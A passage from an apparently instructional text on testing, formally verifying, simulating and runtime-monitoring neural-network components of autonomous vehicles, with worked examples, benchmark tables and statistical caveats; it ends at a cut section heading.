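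Yuan and colleagues keep the score from falling by ignoring any test that would lower it, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10% below the highest. The score also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing. Kim and colleagues prefer to judge coverage measures by whether they expose realistic faults, such as mistakes planted in the training program.

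None of this would fix the main weakness of neuron coverage for safety. As *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out, high coverage may only mean that the test set has the same gaps as the training set. If the training images contained no open umbrellas, the network may have no neurons that respond to them, and a test set without umbrellas can still reach 100% coverage. Reporting neuron coverage therefore adds little to a safety argument.

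### Covering pairs of conditions

Coverage of the operational design domain is a more useful measure, because it counts conditions on the road. A team lists the conditions and their levels, decides which combinations matter, and reports what share of those its tests cover. The six conditions in Paterson and colleagues' road-sign example have 1,728 combinations.

Pairwise testing requires only that every level of one condition appear together with every level of every other condition in at least one test. For example, at least one test must combine heavy rain with a damaged sign, but that pair need not be tested at every level of fog. The six conditions give 183 such pairs, and each test covers 15 of them. At least 16 tests are necessary, because rain and fog, at four levels each, already have 16 combinations. A standard statistical design covers all 183 pairs in 25 tests. At ten images per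 combination, testing the stop sign therefore takes at most 250 images instead of 17,280.

Covering every pair of levels takes fewer tests than covering every full combination, and the difference grows with the number of conditions. Twenty conditions with four levels each have about a trillion combinations but only 3,040 pairs. A randomly chosen test has a 1 in 16 chance of including any given pair, so at each step some test covers at least a sixteenth of the pairs still missing. Choosing such a test each time covers every pair within 125 tests.

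Pairwise tests can miss failures that need three conditions at once. Twenty-five tests include at most 25 of the 64 combinations of rain, fog and glare, so the team should add by hand any triples that its hazard analysis identifies. Ten images per combination are also too few to establish a low failure rate. They have an 89% chance of revealing a fault that affects one image in five, but only a 10% chance of revealing one that affects one in a hundred. Pairwise testing is worth doing early because it can find gross weaknesses with few tests, before the team runs the larger samples needed to establish a failure rate.

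The list of conditions includes only those its writers thought of. Kim and colleagues describe a method that partly avoids this problem. A generative network learns the features along which images vary, and the method measures how many combinations of those features the tests cover. They report a strong correlation between this coverage and fault detection. But the features come from existing images, so the method may still miss a condition that doesn't appear in those images.

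### A proof on two neurons

Tests can only sample the inputs, whereas a proof can cover every input in a range. Consider a toy network with one input, a pixel's brightness x between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, x − 0.5)
y = a − b − 0.1

The network reports a pedestrian if y is above zero. At x = 0.5, y is 0.4, so the network reports a pedestrian. To find out whether a small change in brightness could alter that result, interval bound propagation replaces x with a range and calculates the lowest and highest possible values at each step.

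| Range of x | Range of a | Range of b | Range of y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.5 | Proved |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.7 | Undecided |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 to 0.4 | Proved |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.7 | Proved |

For changes of up to 0.1, the method proves that y stays positive. For changes of up to 0.3, it gives a lowest value of −0.2 for y, so we can't tell whether y stays positive. It gets this figure by combining the lowest a, which occurs at x = 0.2, with the highest b, which occurs at x = 0.8, but x can't have both values at once.

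A complete solver resolves such cases by splitting the problem. In the last two rows, it splits the range at 0.5, where the second neuron switches on, and proves each half separately. If the property is false, the solver eventually finds an input that breaks it. For example, if the last formula had −0.3 instead of −0.1, the solver would return x = 0.2, where y is −0.1.

Solvers can take a long time to finish because a network with 300 neurons that can each be on or off has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, on-off patterns. They are practical only because good bounds let them rule out most of these patterns without examining each one.

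### From collision avoidance to image networks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, became the standard test case for these proofs. Each of its 45 networks has 300 neurons, takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories. Researchers wrote ten properties for the networks. One is that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that there is no conflict. Checking four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each gives 186 problems. The original solver took from seconds to days per problem and never finished some of them.

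In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), each tool had 116 seconds per problem. Three tools solved all 186 problems, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47. A counterexample can be as useful as a proof because it gives engineers a specific situation to investigate. These results from the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, show that some of the competition's other networks were much larger.

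| Network | Size | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 neurons | The advisory scores satisfy a rule for a range of aircraft positions and speeds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | 52 × 52 pixel images | At least one box still finds the object after small pixel changes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | The label survives small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
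| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | The label survives changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The tool proved every property of the largest network and none for the traffic signs, so the outcome depends on more than the number of parameters. The kind of network and the size of the permitted change also matter.

Developers can train a classifier in a way that makes proofs easier, but this lowers its accuracy. One of the competition's classifiers, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 brightness steps out of 255 in every pixel, labelled only 57% of unaltered images correctly. For 35% of images, a solver could prove that the label was correct and would remain so under any such change.

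The solvers themselves can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Many tools also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while a car's processor rounds numbers. A team that relies on a proof should repeat it with an independent tool and leave a margin larger than the rounding error.

### What a pixel proof leaves out

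A pilot can interpret the ACAS Xu properties because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A range of those inputs describes a range of real situations, whereas varying the pixel values around one photograph produces nearly identical photographs.

Suppose a team proves that changing each pixel of one picture by up to two brightness steps cannot alter its pedestrian detector's output. The proof doesn't cover the next frame, in which the pedestrian has moved slightly and thousands of pixels have changed by far more than that. If the detector missed the pedestrian in the original picture, the proof shows that it also misses the pedestrian in every version within the two-step limit. Proofs for 10,000 pictures would still leave out almost every picture the camera will take, and nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian.

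Allowing for realistic movement is difficult. One set of problems in the competition concerns a robot's camera that shifts or turns slightly, with example limits of 0.01 mm and 0.00025 degrees. The winning tool proved 93 of the 100 problems, but a shift of 0.01 mm is tiny compared with the movement of a car, which travels that distance in less than a millionth of a second at 50 km/h.

Pixel-level proofs are therefore worth the effort mainly for protecting against deliberate tampering or small sensor errors whose maximum size is known. Proofs can establish much more for networks with only a few physical inputs, such as a small planner.

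One way to give proofs about images a physical meaning is to put a generator network in front of the network being tested. In another set of the competition's problems, the generator turns a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings into a picture of a car ahead, and the tested network estimates the distance from the picture. A solver can then check the two networks together over a range of distances. The winning tool proved the required property in 8 of these 21 problems, disproved it in 12 and left one unsolved. The proofs hold only for pictures the generator can produce, so the team still has to show that real roads look like them.

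### Proving that the whole loop is safe

A car can be safe even if its detector makes mistakes, as long as the mistakes are small or brief enough for the controller to compensate. Some researchers therefore try to prove properties of the whole closed loop. VNN-COMP does not cover such problems, but Sasaki et al. (2026) report on a separate competition that does. For systems with cameras, one approach is a perception contract, a limit on the estimation error tight enough to prove that the vehicle stays safe. The proof no longer holds if the error exceeds that limit.

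Peper and colleagues replace the fixed limit with a statistical model of perception. They divide the possible states of the vehicle into tiles, collect many images in each, and count how often the network gives each answer. If the network is right on 180 of 200 images in a tile, its true accuracy there is probably between 85% and 94%. A program called a model checker then assumes the worst values within these ranges and calculates the lowest probability that the vehicle completes its task safely.

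Their third step tests whether the model still applies in a new environment. They collect new runs there and estimate the probability that the error rates fall within the old ranges. The final guarantee is that the model fits the new environment with a stated confidence and that, if it does, the vehicle is safe with at least a stated probability.

In Peper and colleagues' simpler example, a simulated agent has to reach a target without hitting a barrier. The method guaranteed a success rate of at least 58%, and the agent succeeded in all 1,000 runs in each of four environments like the original. Confidence that the model fitted these environments was only 65% to 78%. When the researchers shifted the position estimates enough to cut the success rate to about 50% or lower, this confidence dropped to zero. They left smaller shifts, which a car maker would most need to detect, out of the comparison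 because they couldn't tell whether the model should still apply.

The guarantee also depends on how finely the engineers divide the states into tiles. In one comparison, halving the width of the tiles raised the guaranteed probability of success from 4% to 99.98%, although the system hadn't changed. The theorem for new environments is based on the tile that fits worst, but the experiments report the median tile, so up to half the tiles may fit less well than the reported figure suggests.

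Two of the assumptions would be hard to meet on a road. The first is that engineers know exactly how the controller and the vehicle behave, and the second is that the disturbance from the environment at each step is independent of earlier ones. Dirt on a lens breaks the second assumption because it causes the same error in frame after frame, and it undermines the calculation for the No Entry signs in the same way.

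The amount of data required is a further obstacle. Peper and colleagues' other example, the car on the track, has two state variables, which they divided into 1,008 tiles with 100 images each. A pedestrian crossing needs at least four variables, namely the car's distance and speed and the pedestrian's position and speed. With 30 levels for each, that makes 810,000 tiles, or 81 million images at 100 images per tile, not counting variations in weather.

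## Testing planners and whole driving systems in simulation

Proving that a whole driving loop is safe takes more data than most teams can collect, so they usually run the loop in a simulator instead. Such a closed-loop test needs far more computation than an open-loop test on a recorded drive. Much of the research on testing planners is therefore about how far open-loop tests can replace closed-loop tests.

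### How a small error grows

Suppose a network steers a car at 30 km/h and holds the front wheels half a degree too far to the right. In a simple model of a car's motion, the sideways drift after t seconds is about

y = v² · δ · t² / (2L)

where v is the speed, δ the steering error in radians and L the distance between the axles. If L is 2.7 metres, the car is 0.11 metres off course after one second, 0.45 after two and 1 metre after three. The drift grows with the square of the time because the wrong steering angle keeps turning the car, and the more it has turned, the faster it moves away from the middle of the lane.

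This drift never happens in an open-loop test. If the network is half a degree wrong in one frame, the next frame still comes from the middle of the lane, where the human driver was. The test reports an average error of half a degree, which sounds harmless.

In a closed loop, the outcome depends on how the network reacts to its own mistake. If it detects that the car is too far to the right, it steers back. But if its training images all came from the middle of the lane, the view from the edge is unfamiliar, and its errors may grow and push the car further out. In an extreme case, a network might err on 1 step in 1,000 until its first mistake and on every step afterwards. An open-loop test would find errors on 0.1% of steps. In closed-loop drives, the network would err on an average of 9% of steps over 200 steps and 18% over 400.

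Average error also hides the direction of the mistakes. A network that steers one degree too far left and then one too far right makes the car wobble, while one that always steers one degree too far right takes it off the road. Many newer planners output a path for the next few seconds, which a controller turns into steering and braking. *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) warns that inconsistency between successive paths can destabilise the controller. A tester who scores each path alone may miss this inconsistency.

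### Steering networks that passed the test and left the lane

Ul Haq and colleagues measured how often the two kinds of test disagree. They used Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, three networks from a 2016 public competition. The networks' only output is a steering angle, which they compute from camera images. The researchers described driving situations with 32 attributes, such as weather, road shape and speed, and generated 90 scenarios that together covered every possible pair of attribute values.

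In the open-loop test, the simulator supplied images of each scenario with the correct steering angles, and a network passed if its average error was below 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the car and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

| Network | Lane violations in the closed loop | Violations the open-loop test missed | Open-loop alarms without a violation | Scenarios with different results |
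|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 | 40 | 1 | 45.5% |
| Chauffeur | 72 | 57 | 0 | 63.3% |
| Komanda | 76 | 53 | 1 | 60.0% |
| All three | 224 | 150 | 2 | 56.3% |

The open-loop test missed two thirds of the violations. In one scenario the steering error stayed below 1 degree in every image, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. The two alarms without a violation were borderline cases on short roads, and Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that the car would have strayed too far on a longer road.

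An open-loop alarm was almost always right (74 times out of 76), but a pass meant very little, since 150 of the 194 passes coincided with a violation in the closed-loop test. Overall, the open-loop test was correct in 44% of cases. Because the networks failed so often, predicting failure every time without running any test would have been correct in 83%.

Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of threshold. Ul Haq and colleagues derived their threshold of 2.5 degrees from a car that drifts one metre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That is correct for a car travelling in a straight line 2.5 degrees off course. If the angle is that of the front wheels, the formula above gives a drift of one metre in 1.3 seconds and 4 metres in 2.7 seconds, so the threshold was lenient. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving the threshold would still leave many disagreements. Their correlations, which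 don't depend on a threshold, were also weak, below 0.5 for each network.

They then tried to predict when the tests would agree, so that a team could skip the closed-loop runs in those conditions. They identified the attributes that mattered most for each network, had a program learn rules from the results, and ran more scenarios until they knew each rule's accuracy to within about 10 percentage points. The whole project took more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. No rule predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy. The most accurate rule, which was right 95% of the time, predicted disagreement for the Autumn network on curved roads. A team could use such a rule to find where it most needs closed-loop tests. But the rules differed between networks, so a team would have to learn new ones for its own.

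The experiment is limited because it used one simulator and old networks that can't brake. Before the main experiment, Ul Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated sequences with real ones that had similar steering angles. Autumn's and Komanda's average errors on the real and simulated sequences differed by less than 2.5 degrees in about 96% of the pairs, compared with only 66% for Chauffeur, which did worse on simulated images. Some of Chauffeur's violations may therefore be due to the simulator's graphics. Ul Haq and colleagues note that an open-loop test is enough for a component that only warns the driver, because its output doesn't move the car.

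### A replication with a different result

In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) replicated the first version of this experiment, which Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) had published as *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*. They mainly object to averaging the error over a whole drive. If a network is half a degree off for 57 seconds and 10 degrees off for 3 seconds, its average error is just under 1 degree, so it passes. They also object that the steering angles treated as correct were for the path the simulator's autopilot took, where the images differed from those the network saw as it left the lane.

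The researchers' own test used a toy car, one sixteenth of normal size, and a simulated copy of it. They blurred or otherwise damaged the camera images until the car left the track, then calculated the steering error over only the last three seconds before it left. They took the correct steering angle for each image from the most similar image in the training data.

Open-loop and closed-loop results now agreed in 94% and 100% of cases for the two simulated networks, and in 83% and 86% for the physical car. In simulation, the open-loop test missed 2 of 36 failures. When Stocco and colleagues averaged over the whole lap, as in the original experiment, the test missed 20 of the 36.

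These results can be reconciled because a tester can pick out the last three seconds only after a closed-loop run has shown when the car left the track, and the images come from that same run. The replication therefore shows that the steering errors behind a failure are large enough to measure, which helps in diagnosing it, but doesn't let a team skip the run. Ordinary open-loop tests can still benefit from scoring the worst few seconds of a drive as well as the average, though this produces more false alarms. On the physical car, 9 of the 36 trouble-free cases raised one, partly because the networks steered through bends differently from the human driver.

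### Cheaper scores for modern planners

Researchers long judged planners by an open-loop measure, the distance between the planned path and the one a human driver took. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, describe two results that cast doubt on this measure. A simple network that used only the car's own speed and acceleration matched the best planners on nuScenes with no information about the road. In a 2023 contest on nuPlan, a benchmark that simulates traffic from recorded drives, the planner that ranked first in the open-loop test drove poorly in the closed loop.

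The NAVSIM benchmark improves on this by simulating the planned path. Its original score is

score = NC · DAC · (5 · TTC + 2 · C + 5 · EP) / 12

NC stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, DAC for staying on the drivable surface, TTC for keeping enough time before a possible collision, C for comfort and EP for progress. Because NC and DAC multiply everything else, one crash can reduce the score for a scene to zero. However, the planner plans only once, and the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever it does. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, by Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), adds a test of recovery in which the planner plans again after four simulated seconds, using synthetic camera images of the same scene. The images show the scene from positions around the point the human driver reached, up to 2 metres to either side. Results from positions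 near the end of the planner's first path count most. Because the team generates all the images in advance, a scenario needs about 13 calls to the planner, compared with 80 for eight seconds of closed-loop simulation.

The table compares measures that take little compute with two closed-loop scores, one from nuPlan and the other the driving score from Bench2Drive. Bench2Drive is a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator on which other road users react to the tested vehicle. The table gives linear correlations for nuPlan and rank correlations for Bench2Drive.

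| Cheap measure | Closed-loop benchmark | Planners | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human's path | Bench2Drive | 7 | −0.36 (ideal: −1) |
| NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive | 8 | 0.90 |
| NAVSIM, progress only | Bench2Drive | 8 | 0.83 |
| NAVSIM, collisions only | Bench2Drive | 8 | 0.45 |
| Simulating one planned path | nuPlan | 83 | 0.83 |
| Pseudo-simulation | nuPlan | 83 | 0.89 |

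Simulating the plan clearly works better than measuring its distance from a human's plan. But with eight planners, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.90 runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. The weak result for collisions is also a problem for anyone interested in safety. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the narrow range of the collision scores, which all lay between 97.8 and 99.5.

The driving score is a poor measure of safety. Hitting a pedestrian halves the score for that route, so a planner that hit a pedestrian on 2 of the 220 routes and otherwise drove perfectly would score 99.5. That half-point loss is much smaller than the variation between runs of an unchanged planner, which can be about 5 points. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight planners but came only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving slowly. They may be right,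 but they also say that the scoring rules they used for this comparison report slow driving separately, so the cause remains uncertain.

The pseudo-simulation result has a different weakness. The 83 planners received the true positions of everything around them, so the correlation of 0.89 does not test the synthetic images. Cao and colleagues tested those separately with LTF, a planner that drives from camera images. It scored 62.3 on real images, 61.0 on synthetic copies of the same views and 44.2 on synthetic views from off the human's path. Poorer graphics lowered its score by about 1 point, and starting from an unfamiliar position lowered it by about a further 17. The problem that Ul Haq and colleagues found in steering networks from 2016 evidently persists in newer planners.

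Open-loop scores are more trustworthy for comparing versions of one design than for comparing different designs. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo which found that closed-loop failures fell predictably as open-loop error fell within a single family of models, but that this relationship did not hold across families. A team can therefore use open-loop scores to follow its own progress, but they are not a sound basis for choosing between suppliers.

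### Vision-language-action planners

Many of the newest planners build on a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, and add driving actions as an output. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) collects published results for these and some other planners. In this selection, a dash means the survey lists no result.

| Planner | Uses a vision-language model | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score | Routes without an infraction |
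|---|---|---|---|---|
| TakeVLA | Yes | – | 89.7 | 73.7% |
| MAPLE | Yes | – | 88.3 | 70.5% |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 89.1 | 78.8 | 57.7% |
| MindDriver | Yes | – | 65.5 | 39.6% |
| EvaDrive | No | 94.9 | 65.0 | 40.5% |

EvaDrive has the highest NAVSIM score in the survey. AutoVLA scores almost 6 points lower on NAVSIM but 14 points higher than EvaDrive in closed-loop testing, where a system's driving affects the situations it faces next. Scores on the original NAVSIM test have also become close together. EponaV2 and SpanVLA, both built on vision-language models, score 90.4 and 90.3 on it, but 52.0 and 40.1 on navhard, a harder set of scenes that uses pseudo-simulation.

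Even TakeVLA commits an infraction or fails to finish on about 58 of the 220 routes. The benchmark uses routes chosen for their difficult encounters, so this isn't a failure rate for ordinary roads. With only 220 routes, the standard error of TakeVLA's success rate is 3 percentage points, so its lead over MAPLE could be due to chance. The routes cover 44 kinds of situation, with an average of five routes each. A planner that passes all five routes for one kind could still fail in up to 45% of such situations.

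*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) advises researchers to report at least one score from real recordings and one from a closed-loop test with road users who react. This is sensible because recordings contain real images but can't change in response to the planner's actions, while most closed-loop tests can but use artificial images.

### Choosing the scenarios

A team can take its scenarios from recorded drives, build them from combinations of conditions, or have a program search for failures.

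Recorded scenarios are realistic, and if the team samples them at random, they occur about as often in the test as on the road. However, few of them are dangerous. The recorded traffic also responds to what the human driver did rather than to the planner. If the planner brakes earlier than the human did, a replayed car behind may hit it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Replay can also make a planner look safer than it is. Wang and colleagues point out that cutting in just ahead of another car looks safe if that car carries on as recorded, whereas a real driver might brake hard or swerve.

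Combinatorial selection applies pairwise testing to whole scenarios. Ul Haq and colleagues used it to select 90 scenarios from more than 4 billion possible combinations. They also wrote rules to exclude impossible or illegal combinations, such as driving faster than 20 km/h on a steep, curved road.

A search program runs a scenario, measures how close the car came to failing, alters the scenario and keeps the changes that brought the car closer to failure. For a pedestrian crossing, it might adjust the person's starting point and walking speed until the car hits them. The search needs limits, or it will produce scenarios in which the pedestrian runs at 40 km/h or steps out too late for any driver to stop.

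More elaborate searches aren't always better. In *Reinforcement learning for online testing of autonomous driving systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated an experiment in which a search guided by reinforcement learning had beaten random selection, and found that it did not do so in their replication. They traced this partly to the learning algorithm, which had to divide continuously varying situations into coarse steps. A redesigned version did beat random selection. A team that buys or builds a search tool should therefore compare it with random selection, using the same testing budget for both.

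### From failures found to a failure rate

A search that finds 63 failures in 1,000 runs has not shown that the planner fails 6.3% of the time, because it went looking for trouble. To estimate a failure rate, the tester has to weight each run by how much more or less often its scenario occurs on the road than in the test:

failure rate ≈ (1/n) · Σ f(x) · p(x) / q(x)

The sum runs over the n test runs. For a run of scenario x, f(x) is 1 if the planner failed and 0 if it didn't, p(x) is the scenario's share of such situations on the road, and q(x) is its share in the test.

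In the invented example below, another car cuts in ahead. The search has concentrated on short gaps.

| Gap after the other car cuts in | Share on the road | Runs | Failures | Failures per run | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 m | 94% | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 to 20 m | 5% | 300 | 3 | 1% | 0.05% |
| Less than 10 m | 1% | 600 | 60 | 10% | 0.10% |
| All | 100% | 1,000 | 63 | 6.3% | 0.15% |

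Short gaps make up 1% of cases on the road but 60% of the test, so each failure at a short gap counts as one sixtieth of a failure. Each failure at a medium gap counts as one sixth. The weighted failures add up to 1.5 in 1,000 runs, or 0.15%, so the raw failure rate was 42 times too high.

The estimate of 0.15% is still shaky because the row for long gaps contains only 100 runs. None of them failed, but that is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3% at long gaps. Since long gaps make up 94% of cases, the overall rate could also be close to 3%. If 10,000 runs at long gaps produced no failures, long gaps could add at most about 0.03 percentage points to the overall rate. Estimating a failure rate therefore requires devoting many of the runs to the dull scenarios that a search avoids.

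The calculation also requires the tester to know the share of each kind of scenario, both on the road and in the test. The road shares have to come from real driving data. The test shares are hard to determine for a search that changes its behaviour after every run, and if the search never tries some kind of scenario, weighting cannot correct for the omission. The safest procedure is to find the dangerous region with the search first, then fix the share of each kind of scenario, draw new ones at random in those proportions, and calculate the rate from the new runs alone.

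Even a perfect calculation gives only the failure rate in the simulator.

### Checking the simulator

To rely on simulated results, a team needs evidence that the simulated sensors and road users are realistic enough, and the runs repeatable enough, to support its claim.

To check the simulated sensors, the team can recreate recorded moments in the simulator, give the component the real and the simulated images, and compare its outputs. The team should compare both perception and the resulting driving. When the driving model LTF was given synthetic copies of real images, its score for mapping roads and vehicles fell from 46.0 to 37.6, but its planning score hardly changed. The test has to use the component that will go into the car, because two other driving models, Autumn and Chauffeur, responded quite differently to the same simulated images.

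Simulated road users often follow simple rules. In pseudo-simulation, other vehicles adjust their speed to the traffic ahead and stay on the centre line of their lane, and pedestrians follow their recorded paths even if the car being tested has moved into their way. *NAVSIM* (2024) compared its score with closed-loop results and found that replacing replayed traffic with vehicles that react by these rules made little difference to the correlation. This suggests that the choice between the two matters little for ranking planners, but it doesn't show that either kind of traffic resembles real drivers, who may wave the car through or fail to notice it. A team can check the resemblance by comparing simulated and recorded traffic, for example how hard drivers brake when someone cuts in and what gaps they accept at a junction.

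A simulator can give different results for the same planner and scenario. If the 5-point variation on Bench2Drive is a standard deviation, the difference between two planners' scores from a single run each has a standard deviation of 7 points. Averaging ten runs of each planner reduces this to 2.2 points. The team should also record the software versions, because Cao and colleagues found that even a newer release of a standard numerical library could change their scores.

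### A toy car in two worlds

The most direct check is to run the same tests in the simulator and with a physical vehicle. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared the same kind of toy car on an 11-metre track with a simulated copy of both. The researchers matched the camera's height, lens and frame rate, and trained three types of steering network. Each network drove one lap on the real track and one in the simulator for each of 19 kinds of image damage at each of five strengths. Including some additional runs under adversarial attack, they recorded 642 laps.

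Each lap received a severity score based on whether the car left the track, whether it recovered and how early it failed. Under image damage, the scores matched in 58% of the 285 combinations. The physical car did worse in 27% and the simulated car in 15%. Under adversarial attacks, by contrast, the physical car never did worse than the simulated one and did better in 16 of 36 cases, perhaps because noise in real images disrupts a carefully calculated attack.

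For safety, the important cases are those in which the car passes in simulation but fails in reality. Stocco and colleagues examined 86 combinations in which the simulated car completed its lap without leaving the track. The physical car left the track in 25 of them (29%) and didn't recover in 21 of those 25.

On undamaged images, the steering angles in the simulator and on the physical car were statistically indistinguishable, but the paths differed, so comparing only steering angles would have wrongly suggested that the simulator was accurate. The physical car made sharper and more frequent corrections. Stocco and colleagues suggest that this was partly due to noisier images and to the delay between the network's output and the movement of the wheels, which the simulator lacked.

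The networks' uncertainty helped to choose which tests to repeat physically. The researchers ran each network many times on the same image, with random parts of the network switched off, and treated a wide spread of answers as a sign of uncertainty. Skipping the combinations with low uncertainty in simulation would have saved 44 of the 86 physical tests and missed 4 of the 25 failures. That saving is attractive during development, but the method misses too many failures to support a release decision.

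The experiment may overstate the simulator's faults. The researchers trained a separate network for each world, on images from that world, so some of the differences may come from the networks. The car also drove at no more than 5 km/h, on one track and without traffic, so the percentages won't carry over to full-sized cars. A car maker can still use the method by picking at random from the tests that the car passed in simulation, repeating them on a test track and counting the failures. Thirty repeats without a failure would support a claim that fewer than 10% of the simulator's passes are wrong.

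Comparing two simulators is cheaper than testing on a track. Stocco and colleagues recommend using several simulators with different weaknesses, and they mention earlier work in which two simulators agreed poorly. When two simulators give different results for the same scenario, at least one of them is wrong, which makes the scenario a good candidate for the test track.

### Simulators learned from recordings

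Artists and engineers build the scenes in traditional simulators by hand, which limits their realism and variety. Newer simulators learn scenes from recorded drives. AlpaSim, for example, uses neural rendering, in which a trained model draws what the cameras would see from positions the recording car never occupied. It lets the planner drive through the scene in a closed loop. World models also predict how a scene will develop in response to the planner's actions.

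Testing a planner requires more than realistic images. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* argues that a world model must above all get the consequences right, such as whether other drivers react and whether the cars collide. This is hardest in the situations that matter most, because recordings of ordinary drives contain thousands of cars that stay in their lanes and very few that skid into a crossing. A model trained on them may generate a crash that looks convincing but is wrong. Developers also use world models to calculate rewards in training. If they then test the planner in the same model, the planner may pass by exploiting the model's mistakes.

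Physical tests could settle how serious these problems are, but few academic groups can run them. According to the survey, the published tests use such different vehicles, sensors and measures that their results are hard to compare. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown a link between their scores and driving on real roads.

Reconstruction has practical limits too. For pseudo-simulation, it took one to two hours per scene. Cao and colleagues first removed recordings with serious sensor problems, such as water droplets on the lens or glare from the sun, and later discarded scenes that were reconstructed badly. Those sensor problems are among the conditions most likely to make a camera-based planner fail, but a planner can do well on the benchmark without being tested on them.

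## Monitoring the component while it operates

Runtime monitors have to catch errors that the earlier tests didn't provoke. For example, rain can leave water on a car's camera lens, a condition that simulated tests may never include. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists four errors a detector can make: missing an object, reporting one that isn't there, mistaking its type and getting its size wrong. Because a monitor has no labels to check against, it has to infer each of these errors from indirect signs.

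### What a monitor can check

| Kind of monitor | What it checks | What it assumes | What it typically misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input check | Whether the image resembles the training data | The model is reliable on familiar images | Errors on ordinary-looking images |
| Uncertainty | The model's confidence, or disagreement among several models | Wrong answers come with low confidence or disagreement | Errors that all the models make with high confidence |
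| Internal activations | Whether the neurons respond as they did in training | Wrong answers come with new patterns | Errors that produce a familiar pattern |
| Consistency | Whether successive images or different sensors agree | Errors come and go, or affect only one sensor | A person whom every sensor misses in every image |
| Plausibility | Whether the output obeys physics or written rules | Errors break a rule | Wrong answers that are physically possible |

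A simple input check measures an image property such as contrast and raises an alarm if the value drops too low. A more elaborate check uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress the training images and reconstruct them. It reconstructs images less accurately when they are unlike the training images, so a large difference between an image and its reconstruction triggers the alarm.

Uncertainty monitors often start from the probabilities that a classifier gives with its answers. The classifier calculates a raw score s for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

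pᵢ = e^(sᵢ/T) / Σ e^(sⱼ/T)

The softmax temperature, T, is normally 1. The exponential in softmax exaggerates differences between scores, so scores of 6, 2 and 1 give the top class a probability of 98%. Raising T to 3 reduces this to 69%. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothes. With T at 1, it assigned about 4,000 of them to a digit with a probability of at least 95%. Raising T to 3 and rejecting inputs whose top probability was below 60% filtered out much of the clothing without rejecting many digits.

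Another way to measure uncertainty is to train several models separately and compare their answers. Aviation researchers are also applying uncertainty monitors to landing. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) estimate an aircraft's position from images of the runway.

An activation monitor records which neurons in a layer switch on for each training image. Suppose four neurons produced only the patterns 1100 and 0011 in training. A monitor that tolerates one difference accepts 1110 but rejects 1010, which differs from both patterns in two places. Other monitors record the lowest and highest value of each neuron. These ranges can also serve as assumptions in a formal proof about the network's later layers, but they can be too wide. If two neurons always rise and fall together between 0 and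 10, an input that sets one to 10 and the other to 0 falls within both ranges, although no training image produced anything like it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* proposes a more specific check, which discards an estimate if the network's internal representation lacks the features the estimate is known to depend on.

Consistency monitors check for objects that vanish for a few frames or appear in only one of two cameras. Plausibility monitors apply rules, such as a limit on how fast a pedestrian can move. Cheng and colleagues describe a plausibility monitor that divides the image into regions, records the sizes of the labelled objects in each, and raises an alarm when a detected object's size doesn't fit those recorded for its region.

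Simple rules work best in simple surroundings. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* gives the example of a factory robot that compares its braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. On a road, the same rule would stop a car for almost everything, because the laser alone can't distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle.

Developers can also train a second network on the component's past successes and failures to predict new failures. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* describes a variant that uses a pedestrian detector's record at a particular place to decide whether a robot may drive itself there.

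### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

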